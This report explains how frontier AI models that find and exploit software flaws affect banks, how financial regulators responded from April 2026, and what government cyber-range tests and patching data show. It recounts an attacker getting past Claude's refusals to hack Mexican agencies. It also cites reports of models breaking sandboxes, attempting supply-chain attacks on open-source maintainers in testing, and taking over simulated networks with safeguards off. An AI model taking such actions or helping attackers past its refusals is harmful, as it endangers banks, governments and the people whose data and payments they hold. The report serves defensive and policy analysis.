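# Frontier AI models that find software flaws: how banks use them and how financial regulators respond

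## The models, the regulators and the meeting of April 2026

Frontier models are the most capable general AI models at a given time. Since April 2026, the strongest of them have been able to find software flaws that the software's makers did not know about, and to write code that turns those flaws into working attacks. Banks depend on software, much of it from outside suppliers, and finance ministries, central banks and bank supervisors soon began to treat this ability as a danger to the financial system. Many also urge banks to use the same models to defend themselves.

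On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview and declined to release it to the public. Anthropic said Mythos could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user directed it to, according to a law firm's summary for clients, Sullivan & Cromwell's *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026). Anthropic had not trained it for that. The ability came with general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which is a reason to expect it in other companies' models too, and Anthropic predicted that it would soon spread. The company initially gave about 40 organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing.

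The same day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve (the US central bank), gathered the heads of large US banks at the Treasury in Washington. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), the first report of the meeting, named five of them: Jane Fraser of Citigroup, Ted Pick of Morgan Stanley, Brian Moynihan of Bank of America, Charlie Scharf of Wells Fargo and David Solomon of Goldman Sachs. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase could not attend. Regulators class all these banks as systemically important, meaning that the failure of any one could damage the wider financial system.

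The meeting was closed, and the first reports relied on unnamed sources. They said Bessent and Powell wanted to make sure that the banks knew of the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions. Kevin Hassett, the White House's chief economic adviser, then confirmed the meeting on Fox News. He said Bessent and Powell "went through the cyber risks" with the bankers (Claims Journal, *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say*, 2026). Solomon later spoke about the meeting on the record when Goldman reported its quarterly earnings. In a speech on 27 April, *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (2026), Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, called such discussions extremely beneficial.

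These witnesses agree on what the meeting was about but differ on how urgent it was. Hassett spoke of "a sense of urgency". In an interview of 13 April, Semafor's *Bessent* (2026), Bessent called the coverage "overdramatized" and said that the bankers simply happened to be in town. The Financial Services Forum, which represents the eight largest US banks, was indeed meeting that week. According to Banking Dive, Solomon said the group had met the Treasury about cyber risk before. The headlines therefore probably made the meeting sound more dramatic than it was. But they seem to have been about right on the level of concern, since Bessent said in the same interview that cyber incidents had become both more likely and more severe.

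Outlook Business' *US Authorities Urge Wall Street Banks to Test Anthropic Mythos AI*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the officials encouraged the banks at the meeting to try Mythos on their own systems. The evidence for this is thinner than for the other details. Bessent was vaguer, saying he wanted the bankers' "thoughts on the way forward", though Solomon did say within days that Goldman had the model and was working closely with Anthropic.

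Other countries moved almost as fast. Canada's finance ministry and central bank met the country's bank executives on 10 April, and Mythos was among the topics. A week later, the Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026) described international financial officials as preoccupied with the subject. Dan Katz, deputy head of the International Monetary Fund, expected it to dominate the international agenda for months. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, called Anthropic a responsible company but worried about the same technology falling into the wrong hands.

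### One flaw, from discovery to repair

An invented case may help to show what worried them. A bank lets its business customers send payment orders as files. A gateway, a program the bank bought from a software company, reads each file. One part of the gateway checks the amount against the customer's limit, and another part sends the money. Every order should contain one amount, but somebody sends an order with two. The checking part reads the first amount, $900, and approves the order. The sending part reads the last amount, $9 million, and pays that out. Each part works as its programmers intended, but they wrote the two parts years apart and made different assumptions about a case nobody expected.

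The mismatch is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker could use. It is also a zero-day while the software company does not know about it, because the company has had zero days to fix it. A vulnerability can exist for years without harming anyone, because an attacker still needs an exploit, meaning code or a method that turns the vulnerability into a working attack. Here the exploit could be a short program that logs in with a customer's stolen password, writes orders with two amounts and keeps each payment small enough to avoid triggering the bank's fraud alarms. The attacker might get the password through a second, minor flaw in the login page. Attackers often combine flaws like this, and Anthropic reported that Mythos was better than any earlier model at chaining vulnerabilities that are not critical on their own.

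A human specialist could find the mismatch by reading the gateway's code for long enough. An AI model does this work as an agent, meaning it plans and carries out many steps with software tools. Its operator supplies a copy of the gateway and a test machine. The agent reads the code until it finds the two places that handle the amount, writes an order with two amounts, sends it to the test gateway and checks the output. If the output shows no flaw, the agent changes the order and tries again. Once the gateway sends out the wrong sum, the agent writes up the flaw and attaches the order as proof.

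These steps are the same whoever carries them out, so the process that gives a bank's security team a bug report also gives a criminal with a copy of the same gateway most of an exploit.

If the bank finds the flaw first, its team privately tells the software company, whose engineers write a patch, a software change that removes the vulnerability. Here, the patch makes the gateway reject any order with more than one amount. The flaw is then no longer a zero-day, but every bank is exposed until it installs the patch. According to Sullivan & Cromwell's memo, a company needs a complete and current inventory of its devices and applications, enough trained people to test and install patches on time, and a way to track which machines it has missed.

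The invented bank's inventory lists the gateway on six servers but omits a seventh at a foreign branch. Tests then show that the patch would block the payroll of a large employer, whose old accounting program has always added a harmless second amount in another currency. The bank has to persuade the employer to change its files before it can go ahead. It waits for a quiet weekend, installs the patch and confirms that all seven servers run the new version. Finally, it searches its old records for orders with two amounts, in case someone else had found the flaw earlier. This whole process, from assessing the flaw to patching, testing and installing, is called remediation. It might take the bank a month to remove a flaw that the agent found in one night.

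The case also illustrates three terms that supervisors use all the time. The software company is a third party, an outside supplier the bank depends on, as are cloud providers and AI companies. The bank cannot write the patch itself and has to wait for the supplier. Operational resilience is the bank's ability to keep critical services running, or restore them quickly, when systems fail. If the bank has to switch the gateway off for two days, a resilient bank still sends wage payments by another route. Systemic risk is the risk that trouble spreads until the financial system as a whole stops working properly. Forty banks may have bought the same gateway, and an attacker who can freeze one of them can try the other thirty-nine. If those attacks succeed, even banks that never used the gateway would not receive payments they were expecting.

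*Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) reports that Bessent took a larger part in AI policy after financial institutions warned that advanced models could leave critical infrastructure vulnerable, including the Federal Reserve's payment systems. The best known of these systems is Fedwire, a financial market infrastructure, which means a shared system that carries payments, or clears and settles trades, for many institutions. In the first three months of 2026, banks and other users made more than 54 million transfers over Fedwire, worth more than $283 trillion. Private alternatives exist but lack the capacity for all of that traffic. The models made an existing problem more pressing. For years before Mythos, banks had been working with the Treasury and the Federal Reserve on other ways to move money in an outage.

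### Who can require what of a bank

Most of the public bodies that have spoken about these models cannot order a bank to do anything, so it helps to sort them by their powers.

- Finance ministries, such as the US Treasury, set policy, propose laws and bring people together. They generally do not examine banks themselves.
- Central banks manage the currency, lend to banks that run short of cash and often operate the main payment systems. The Federal Reserve runs Fedwire, which makes it a possible target as well as an overseer.
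- Supervisors examine individual banks and can require changes of them. In the United States the Federal Reserve shares this work with two other agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The European Central Bank directly supervises the largest banks of the euro area, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, supervises British ones. Supervisors send in examiners, issue guidance and set capital requirements. As Bloomberg notes, banks already have to hold some capital against operational risks, which include cyberattacks.
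- Some bodies watch the financial system as a whole. The European Systemic Risk Board does this for the European Union and can issue warnings and recommendations; the authorities that receive a recommendation must act on it or explain why they do not. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has more power, since it can direct the British regulators to use certain tools, but it cannot single out one bank. The US counterpart, the Financial Stability Oversight Council, brings the federal regulators together under the Treasury secretary.
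- International bodies mostly coordinate. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) brings together the finance ministries, central banks and regulators of the major economies and agrees common standards. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) serves central banks and hosts the committee that writes the global rules on bank capital. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) reviews its members' economies and lends to governments. The G7 is a forum of seven rich democracies. Their standards and advice reach a bank only when a national authority, or the European Union, turns them into rules.

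Some of these people and institutions have more than one role. Bowman oversees bank supervision at the Federal Reserve and chairs the FSB committee on supervisory and regulatory cooperation. Powell's institution, the Federal Reserve, is both a central bank and a supervisor, and some of Bloomberg's sources took his presence at the April meeting as a sign that the officials had systemic risk in mind. A Treasury secretary's warning does not bind a bank as a supervisor's order does, but it is a strong hint about what examiners will ask next.

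US federal documents have called artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence" since President Trump signed the order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026) on 29 September 2026. The order changes the name but keeps the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, according to the text quoted in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

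### What the authorities expected, and what they now have to settle

The financial authorities had partly anticipated this. US officials named AI as a potential risk to financial stability in 2023, according to CBS News' *Fed Chair Jerome Powell, Treasury's Bessent and top bank CEOs met*. The G7 Cyber Expert Group (2025), which advises the G7's finance ministers and central bank governors, published a statement on AI in October 2025, six months before Mythos. The statement listed "automated exploit development" among the ways AI could help attackers, alongside phishing and evasive malware. It described automated exploit development mainly as faster reconnaissance and set no guidance or regulatory expectations.

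After April, the authorities faced two questions that people often confuse in public discussion. The first is how banks should withstand attackers who have such models. Every bank faces this problem, including a small one that has never used a frontier model. Much of the answer is familiar security work done faster: knowing what software the bank runs, patching it, limiting how far an intruder can get, and recovering when something fails.

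The other question is whether banks should run the models themselves, and under what controls. A bank that uses an agent to search its payment gateway for flaws may find them before a criminal does. But it has to give the agent access to sensitive code and systems, and it comes to depend on another third party, the AI company. The G7 group had already warned that an incident at a widely used AI provider could affect many financial institutions at once. In April 2026 most banks did not yet have this choice, and Bowman said that banks of all sizes had expressed concern about access to Mythos.

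## What tests and recorded attacks show

Much of what financial authorities say about these models' abilities comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that has tested AI models' hacking skills since 2023.

### AISI's tests of spring 2026

AISI sets two kinds of test. In the shorter kind, called capture-the-flag tasks, the model has to find and exploit a weakness that AISI has planted in a small, self-contained system, then retrieve a hidden piece of text. The suite has about 95 tasks at four levels, the highest of which, expert, calls for a specialist with ten or more years of experience. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview passed 68.6% of them and GPT-5.5, from OpenAI, the US company behind ChatGPT, passed 71.4%, according to *A Mythos moment?*, a bulletin by BIS staff (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026).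 The first published figure for Mythos was 73%, in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

The suite contains at most a few dozen expert tasks, so gaps this small do not show which model is better. It matters more that OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the general public, with some safeguards against misuse, on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos and judged it too dangerous for general release.

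Each short task tests one skill, but a real intruder has to string together dozens of actions over hours or days. To test whether models can do this, AISI builds simulated networks called cyber ranges. The best known, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's network, with about 20 machines in four separate zones. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, the last of which gives it control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. The model works alone and may use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that AI models read and write and that AI companies charge for.

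The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested took over the network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos was also the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on a power plant. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

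Secondary accounts sometimes misidentify the OpenAI model. *When machines attack* (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026), a paper from the BIS's Financial Stability Institute, credits the 3 successes to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a variant for approved security users, but AISI names the standard GPT-5.5. The error matters little, because OpenAI describes the variant as more willing to do security work rather than much better at it.

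The design of The Last Ones made it easier than a real target in several ways:

- Nobody defended the network, and it had no defensive software.
- The model paid no price for actions that would set off alarms in a real company.
- The builders had put in a route for it to find.
- The range held fewer systems, users and files than a real company's network, as Crisanto and colleagues note from the technical paper by Folkerts and colleagues that describes both ranges.

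AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it had access to the network. AISI could not say whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended systems.

AISI also tracks the length of tasks that models can handle, measured by the time a human expert would take. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from its November estimate of 8 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend. It is hard to tell by how much, because only six tasks in the suite take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos solved all six every time.

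### From a known flaw to an exploit

ExploitGym is a set of tests that measures whether an AI agent can turn a known vulnerability into a working exploit. Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026) attributes it to a collaboration led by the University of California, Berkeley. The tests are based on 898 known vulnerabilities in real software. The agent receives evidence that a flaw exists and has to produce an exploit that does something harmful, such as reading protected data. The tests don't measure whether the agent can find unknown flaws.

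In the figures that Crisanto and colleagues reproduce, Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 157 of the 898 flaws and GPT-5.5 for 120. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.4, produced them for 54, and Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, for 15. Anthropic's best result therefore rose about tenfold in two months. Mythos still failed on roughly five flaws out of six, but this offers defenders limited comfort because the attacker chooses which flaws to use.

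According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, some people argued that Anthropic had exaggerated, since GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview in a range of cyber tests and had launched without causing a catastrophe. This is some evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but little evidence that the models' abilities were overstated, and the next models were much more capable.

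### The leading models in late 2026

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports results from the institute's hardest range so far. Zero Energy simulates a company network with stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organisations on cyber defence, reviewed the design.

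GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's current leading model, took over the network in all 12 attempts. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in all 11 completed attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to selected partners in June, failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful attempt took 15.4 hours, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

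The test was easier than a real attack would be. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the model refuse such work, nobody was watching the simulated network, and a setup error gave the model a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. A criminal with an ordinary account would have to get past the safeguards first. But these conditions don't easily account for the improvement since April. In about seven months, the best result rose from 3 successes in 10 attempts on a weakly defended network to 12 in 12 on a harder one.

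There is no equally good public measure for Anthropic's leading model. AISI's December report covers only OpenAI's models, though AISI expects to test other companies' models on such ranges too. Anthropic offers its model as Claude Fable 5.2 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5.2 for approved organisations. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model has improved at finding flaws.

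### What an attempt costs

Aldasoro and colleagues assume that a full attack, from first access to final goal, uses about 100 million tokens. At July 2026 prices, they estimate that this would cost $5,000 to $10,000 on Mythos Preview, about a fifth of that on other frontier models, and as little as $50 to $100 on the cheapest ones. AISI itself paid quite different amounts, which it reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The paper compares closed models with GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

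| Source | What it priced | Model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aldasoro and colleagues | 100 million tokens | Claude Mythos Preview | $5,000–10,000 |
| | | Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5, GPT-5.5 | about $1,000–2,000 |
| | | Cheapest models | from $50–100 |
| AISI | A range attempt of 100 million tokens | Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | about $85 |
| | | GLM-5.2 | about $46 |
| | | DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 |
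| Constantin | Median successful attempt on Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | $429 |
| | | GPT-6.2 Astra | $168 |

The two estimates differ by a factor of more than ten for Claude Opus models of neighbouring generations. A likely reason is that an agent repeatedly sends the same material to the model as it works, and AI companies charge much less for text the model has recently processed. The BIS calculation mentions only ordinary input and output prices, so it is probably too high for most models, and the Zero Energy figures support this. Prices are also falling. Anthropic now charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Mythos 5.2, so 100 million tokens would cost between $800 and $4,000 even without a discount.

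A low cost per attempt does not guarantee a low cost per success. In July 2026 AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on The Last Ones with the usual limit of 100 million tokens. Kimi K3 took over the network in 1 of 10 attempts, while the two best closed models had done so in 6 and 7 of 10, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). DeepSeek V4-Pro, at $1.19 an attempt, did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which trailed the best models even when it was new.

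An attacker's cost per success is the price of an attempt divided by the success rate. A $50 attempt that works one time in ten costs $500 per success, and so does a $300 attempt that works six times in ten. If the cheaper model always gets stuck at the same step, more attempts will not help. Failed attempts have no consequences in these simulations, but on a real bank's network each one may alert the security team and close the attacker's route. Still, none of these sums would deter an organised criminal group. Skill, access to a capable model and the risk of detection probably constrain attackers more than cost does.

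### How far open-weight models lag

Open-weight models matter mainly because nobody can supervise their use. OpenAI or Anthropic can block a suspicious request or close an account. But once a developer has published a model's parameters, users can remove its safeguards and run it on their own machines, and the developer cannot withdraw it.

AISI measures the lag by finding the closed model that an open-weight model roughly matches and counting the months between their releases. In July 2026 it put the lag on cyber tasks at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a Claude model released four months earlier on the short tasks, but only one released seven months earlier on the ranges. AISI considers the range result weaker evidence because it has few ranges. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which combines results into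 a single cyber score, put the lag at 6 to 7 months in October, when the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3.

Developers' own figures can suggest a smaller gap. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 had scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but trailed both at developing exploits. The model's developer, Z.ai, reported that it solved 105 of 869 tasks on ExploitGym, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. That is close to GPT-5.5's result from the spring, but the comparison is rough because the number of tasks differs. Z.ai held back the model's parameters for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards.

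In the newest result, dated 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's latest open-weight model matched Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger security than the old ones. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. Mythos 5 dates from June, and Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its parameters in November, so the lag has stayed at about four to five months.

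Epoch AI judged Mythos 5 a modest improvement on Mythos Preview in cyber tests. Anyone with the necessary hardware can therefore now run a model with roughly the level of ability that brought the bank chiefs to the Treasury in April. Plans that rely on keeping such models away from attackers give defenders at most a few months' head start with each new generation.

### Attacks in Mexico and South Korea

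The best documented case of a large AI-assisted attack began before any of these models appeared. Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, one attacker broke into nine Mexican government agencies and took more than 150 gigabytes of data on up to 195 million people. That exceeds Mexico's population, so the figure probably includes duplicates or people who have died. Crisanto and colleagues describe the attack, drawing on an investigation by the company Gambit Security.

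The attacker used two commercial products, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They sped up much of the technical work and turned raw data from hundreds of servers into usable intelligence, which would normally take a team of analysts. By one estimate, Claude Code, whose cheapest subscription costs about $20 a month, carried out 75% of the remote hacking activity. But a person directed the campaign throughout and broke into several of the victims manually. Claude repeatedly refused requests or asked for proof of authorisation, and the attacker found ways round this.

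The agencies could have dealt with many of their weaknesses through ordinary measures: installing patches, changing passwords and keys regularly, dividing networks into separate zones and monitoring individual machines for intruders. The case therefore shows how much one person can do with AI against poor defences, but not whether such models can get past good ones.

The South Korean case concerns banks directly, but there is much less public evidence about it. In October 2026 the US security company CrowdStrike said that a person in China had likely used a Chinese-developed AI agent together with Claude Code to hack South Korean banks, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). This one-sentence account is evidence that attackers have used these tools against banks, but it supports little else because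 it doesn't name the banks, mention any losses, or specify how much the person did by hand or which safeguards failed.

Broader figures suggest that such attacks are becoming more common. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026. The share of users it classed as medium or high risk rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. For a while, the predicted rise in attacks did not happen. Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that software makers were issuing patches at record rates in September, but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks.

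By 24 November the NCSC had changed its assessment. It described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, with victims in several sectors (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The agency attributed the lower cost of attacks to freely available hacking frameworks, which attackers combine with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. It said none of the weaknesses involved were new.

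### What follows for a well-defended bank

A well-defended bank patches quickly, limits what each user and machine can reach, and has people watching its network day and night. Zero Energy comes closest to testing the first two defenses, and its result should worry any bank that relies on them alone. GPT-6.2 Astra found its own way through a network that specialists had spent months securing. It succeeded every time, with the safeguards off and no one to interrupt it.

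A median attempt lasted 15.4 hours, which would give an alert security team many chances to notice something, but AISI's test cannot show how often a real team would do so. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, provides some evidence. The model scored 52% on evasion, almost the same as the 51% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its other scores improved more, from 94% to 100% on simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Irregular concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

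OpenAI's rating of GPT-6 Astra seems to contradict this, but the rating does not require the model to have beaten a fully defended organisation. The company places Astra at the "Critical" level of its safety framework, the first model it has put there, and AISI said the Zero Energy results support that rating for both Astra models. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches this level if it can either develop working zero-day exploits in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out a whole attack on a hardened target from a general instruction. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that Astra has found exploitable zero-days in browsers and operating systems on its own, which fits the first description. The two companies may also mean different things by "hardened".

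OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation in July, so test results do carry over to real systems to some extent. But the public evidence here does not show that a model has defeated a large bank with good defences and an active security team, or that one could not. The results have changed quickly, so a bank would be unwise to treat this lack of evidence as protection.

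Many banks depend on old systems and on suppliers whose flaws they cannot fix themselves. In November, Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said he expected the coming rise in incidents to come from vulnerabilities that organisations had tolerated for far too long and that attackers could now find and exploit on a large scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

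## Why faster discovery of flaws strains banks

Banks have tolerated old vulnerabilities partly because repairs are slow and can break working systems. For years the risk was manageable because an attacker who learned of a flaw usually needed days or weeks to write an exploit, and banks built their repair routines around that delay. Frontier models shorten the delay and uncover more flaws, so banks have to make more repairs in less time.

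### The steps of a repair, and the time for each

By custom, whoever reports a flaw keeps quiet about it while the software's maker writes a patch. For severe flaws, this period often lasts up to 90 days, according to the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB). Its *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) counts the period among the "time buffers" that banks' defences rely on. The bank usually doesn't know about the flaw during this time. It relies on attackers not knowing either, which is a weaker assumption now that many people can run similar models on the same code.

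Software makers also receive more reports than they can handle. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes backlogs that have forced some bug-reporting programmes to close, including the one for cURL, a data-transfer tool built into many other programs. Crisanto and colleagues note that Anthropic reported Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in important software. In a separate document, Anthropic said that more than 99% of the flaws Mythos had found still had no patch.

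Once a flaw is public, it gets an entry in a catalogue and a severity score of up to 10. According to Aldasoro and colleagues, the score is higher if the flaw is easy to exploit, requires no special access and could cause severe damage, and a flaw that scores 9 or more is critical. A bank's staff then judge how likely an attack is and how much it would harm the bank. This used to leave them with a short list of urgent flaws, and the rest could wait. But each flaw needs its own assessment, so many critical flaws at once delay the whole process.

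A low severity score is also less reassuring than it was, because models can chain minor flaws into a serious attack. When the FCA (Financial Conduct Authority), a British regulator, asked firms in 2026 how they were using and preparing for frontier models, several said they now focus more on the disruption a whole attack path could cause than on the rating of each flaw. Firms that run the models themselves also add to their own workload. Even after experts discard a large share of what the models report, the genuine flaws put considerable pressure on repair teams.

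The bank also has to find every machine that runs the faulty software, including any missing from its inventory, like the seventh server in the payment gateway case. A flaw in an open-source component is harder to trace, because the component may be inside a supplier's product without the bank knowing. EU rules require banks to keep registers of their technology suppliers, but the ESRB warns that these may miss such dependencies.

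When the patch comes out, the bank has to test and install it. Kevin Jones, head of information security at the drug company Bayer, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Patch Responsibility Remains Up for Grabs as AI Unearths Decades of Flaws* that the usual allowance is seven to ten days if there is no known public exploit. This is general practice in large companies, not a banking rule. Jones added that technology suppliers he had spoken to thought the average time to exploit a flaw had fallen from days to hours.

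One reason for the hurry is that a patch can reveal the flaw it fixes. It changes the flawed part of a program, so anyone who compares the old and new versions can see where to look. Engineers call this reverse engineering. An attacker who noticed the gateway's new check could guess that the old version mishandles orders with two amounts, then look for banks that still run it.

Skilled people could always reverse-engineer a patch to find the flaw it fixes, but it took them time. According to the ESRB, models can now do this consistently and very quickly, and can reportedly get from a patch to a working exploit in well under a day. The ESRB describes "unpatchable time windows", in which attackers can reverse-engineer a patch and exploit the flaw before a bank can install the patch on a critical system. Google reported in November that criminals were using language models in this way (Grantham-Philips,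 Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*).

VentureBeat gives two examples of how quickly attackers now exploit critical flaws, both in open-source programming tools. They exploited a flaw in Langflow 20 hours after its disclosure, although nobody had published a demonstration of the attack, and one in Marimo after 9 hours and 41 minutes. Two cases don't establish an average, but a bank that allowed itself seven days to patch would have been too late for both.

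Before installing a patch, the bank tests it on a copy of the system to check that payments, logins and reports still work. It then usually waits for a maintenance window, a quiet period when it can take the system down. According to Crisanto and colleagues, the Institute of International Finance, an association of financial firms, argues that banks should now patch outside these windows too. The institute wants people to see planned downtime as a sign of responsible security rather than a failure.

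If the patch breaks something, the bank can go back to the old version. This restores the service but also the flaw, which attackers can now look for by studying the patch. Going back used to be a fairly safe last resort, but now the bank may have to choose between a broken system and an exposed one, unless it can protect the old version another way while it waits for a better patch.

### More flaws, and a smaller share fixed

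Aldasoro and colleagues counted critical flaws in the US government's public catalogue. The average rose from about 7 a day in 2018–21 to 10 a day in 2022–25, and to almost 20 a day between 1 April and 18 May 2026. They suggest that the latest jump may be related to Mythos and other coding models, but they warn that the counts don't measure AI's abilities alone. The software industry and the number of people looking for flaws have also grown. The 2026 figure covers only seven weeks.

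Later figures also suggest a rise, but they include flaws of every severity, so they don't extend the BIS series. Reuters' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) quotes Josh Bressers of the security company VulnCheck as saying that 100,000 vulnerabilities had been publicly disclosed in 2026 by mid-November, or about 310 a day. The security company Qualys counted more than 1,200 flaws that Microsoft had dealt with in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025.

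The best figures on repairs come from the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* by Verizon, a US telecoms company. Verizon calls a flaw critical if the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lists it in its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. This catalogue is much shorter than the list of flaws that score 9 or more. Organisations fully fixed 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. The sample covered more than 13,000 organisations, and the median number of these flaws each had to patch rose from 11 to 16, as CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* reports.

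Verizon's data end in 2025, before the strongest models appeared, so Mythos did not cause this decline. Qualys, which supplied the repair data, attributes it to the volume of flaws rather than a lack of effort. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) counts each flaw on each machine as one instance, and the number of instances rose from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. The median instance still took nine days to close, but 35% were open after 28 days, up from 27% a year earlier.

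The nine-day and 43-day figures probably differ because Qualys measures how long it takes to repair one machine, while Verizon measures how long an organisation takes to repair all its affected machines. A bank can patch most of its servers in a week and then need another month for the rest, and an attacker may need only one unpatched server.

Abbasi concludes that only automated repair can close the gap, since more staff and better tools have not. Qualys sells software for managing vulnerabilities, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the growth in workload is hard to dispute. Verizon's overall figures do not show whether banks are better at patching than the average organisation. In its data on finance and insurance, attackers got in through a vulnerability in 22% of breaches, compared with 31% across all industries. They used phishing to get in in 20% of the sector's breaches,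 so faster patching would deal with only part of the problem.

### An invented backlog

A small difference in speed can produce a large backlog. Suppose 5% of new critical flaws affect a bank and its team can fix five a week. Both of these numbers are invented, but the daily counts come from the BIS.

| New critical flaws a day | Flaws affecting the bank each week | Fixes a week | Backlog after a year |
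|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.5 | 5 | 0 |
| 20 | 7 | 5 | 104 |

The team has time to spare at the old rate, but at the new rate it falls behind by two flaws a week, leaving 104 waiting after a year. If the team handles flaws in the order they arrive, one that arrives at that point will wait about 21 weeks.

Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, a US non-profit group, hopes the surge is temporary. He told Forlini (2026), in *A failure of implementation*, that discovery and patching would follow a bell curve, slowing once organisations had fixed the underlying problems in their software. Aldasoro and colleagues call it an open question whether the pace of fixes will stay high. Even if the count dropped back to 10 a day after one year, the invented bank's team would have spare capacity for only 1.5 fixes a week and would need about 69 weeks to clear the backlog.

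The hypothetical team would have to hire 40% more people just to keep its backlog from growing. According to Forlini, Bank of America disclosed in October that it had added 1,000 contractors to 3,000 of its own staff to patch flaws that Mythos had exposed. Few banks can afford to hire on that scale, and the ESRB expects the burden to fall hardest on less well-equipped institutions, because some of the costs are the same whatever a bank's size. Extra engineers may also have to wait for other people to finish their work. The FCA tells firms to look for bottlenecks in steps such as checking findings, testing patches and approving emergency changes.

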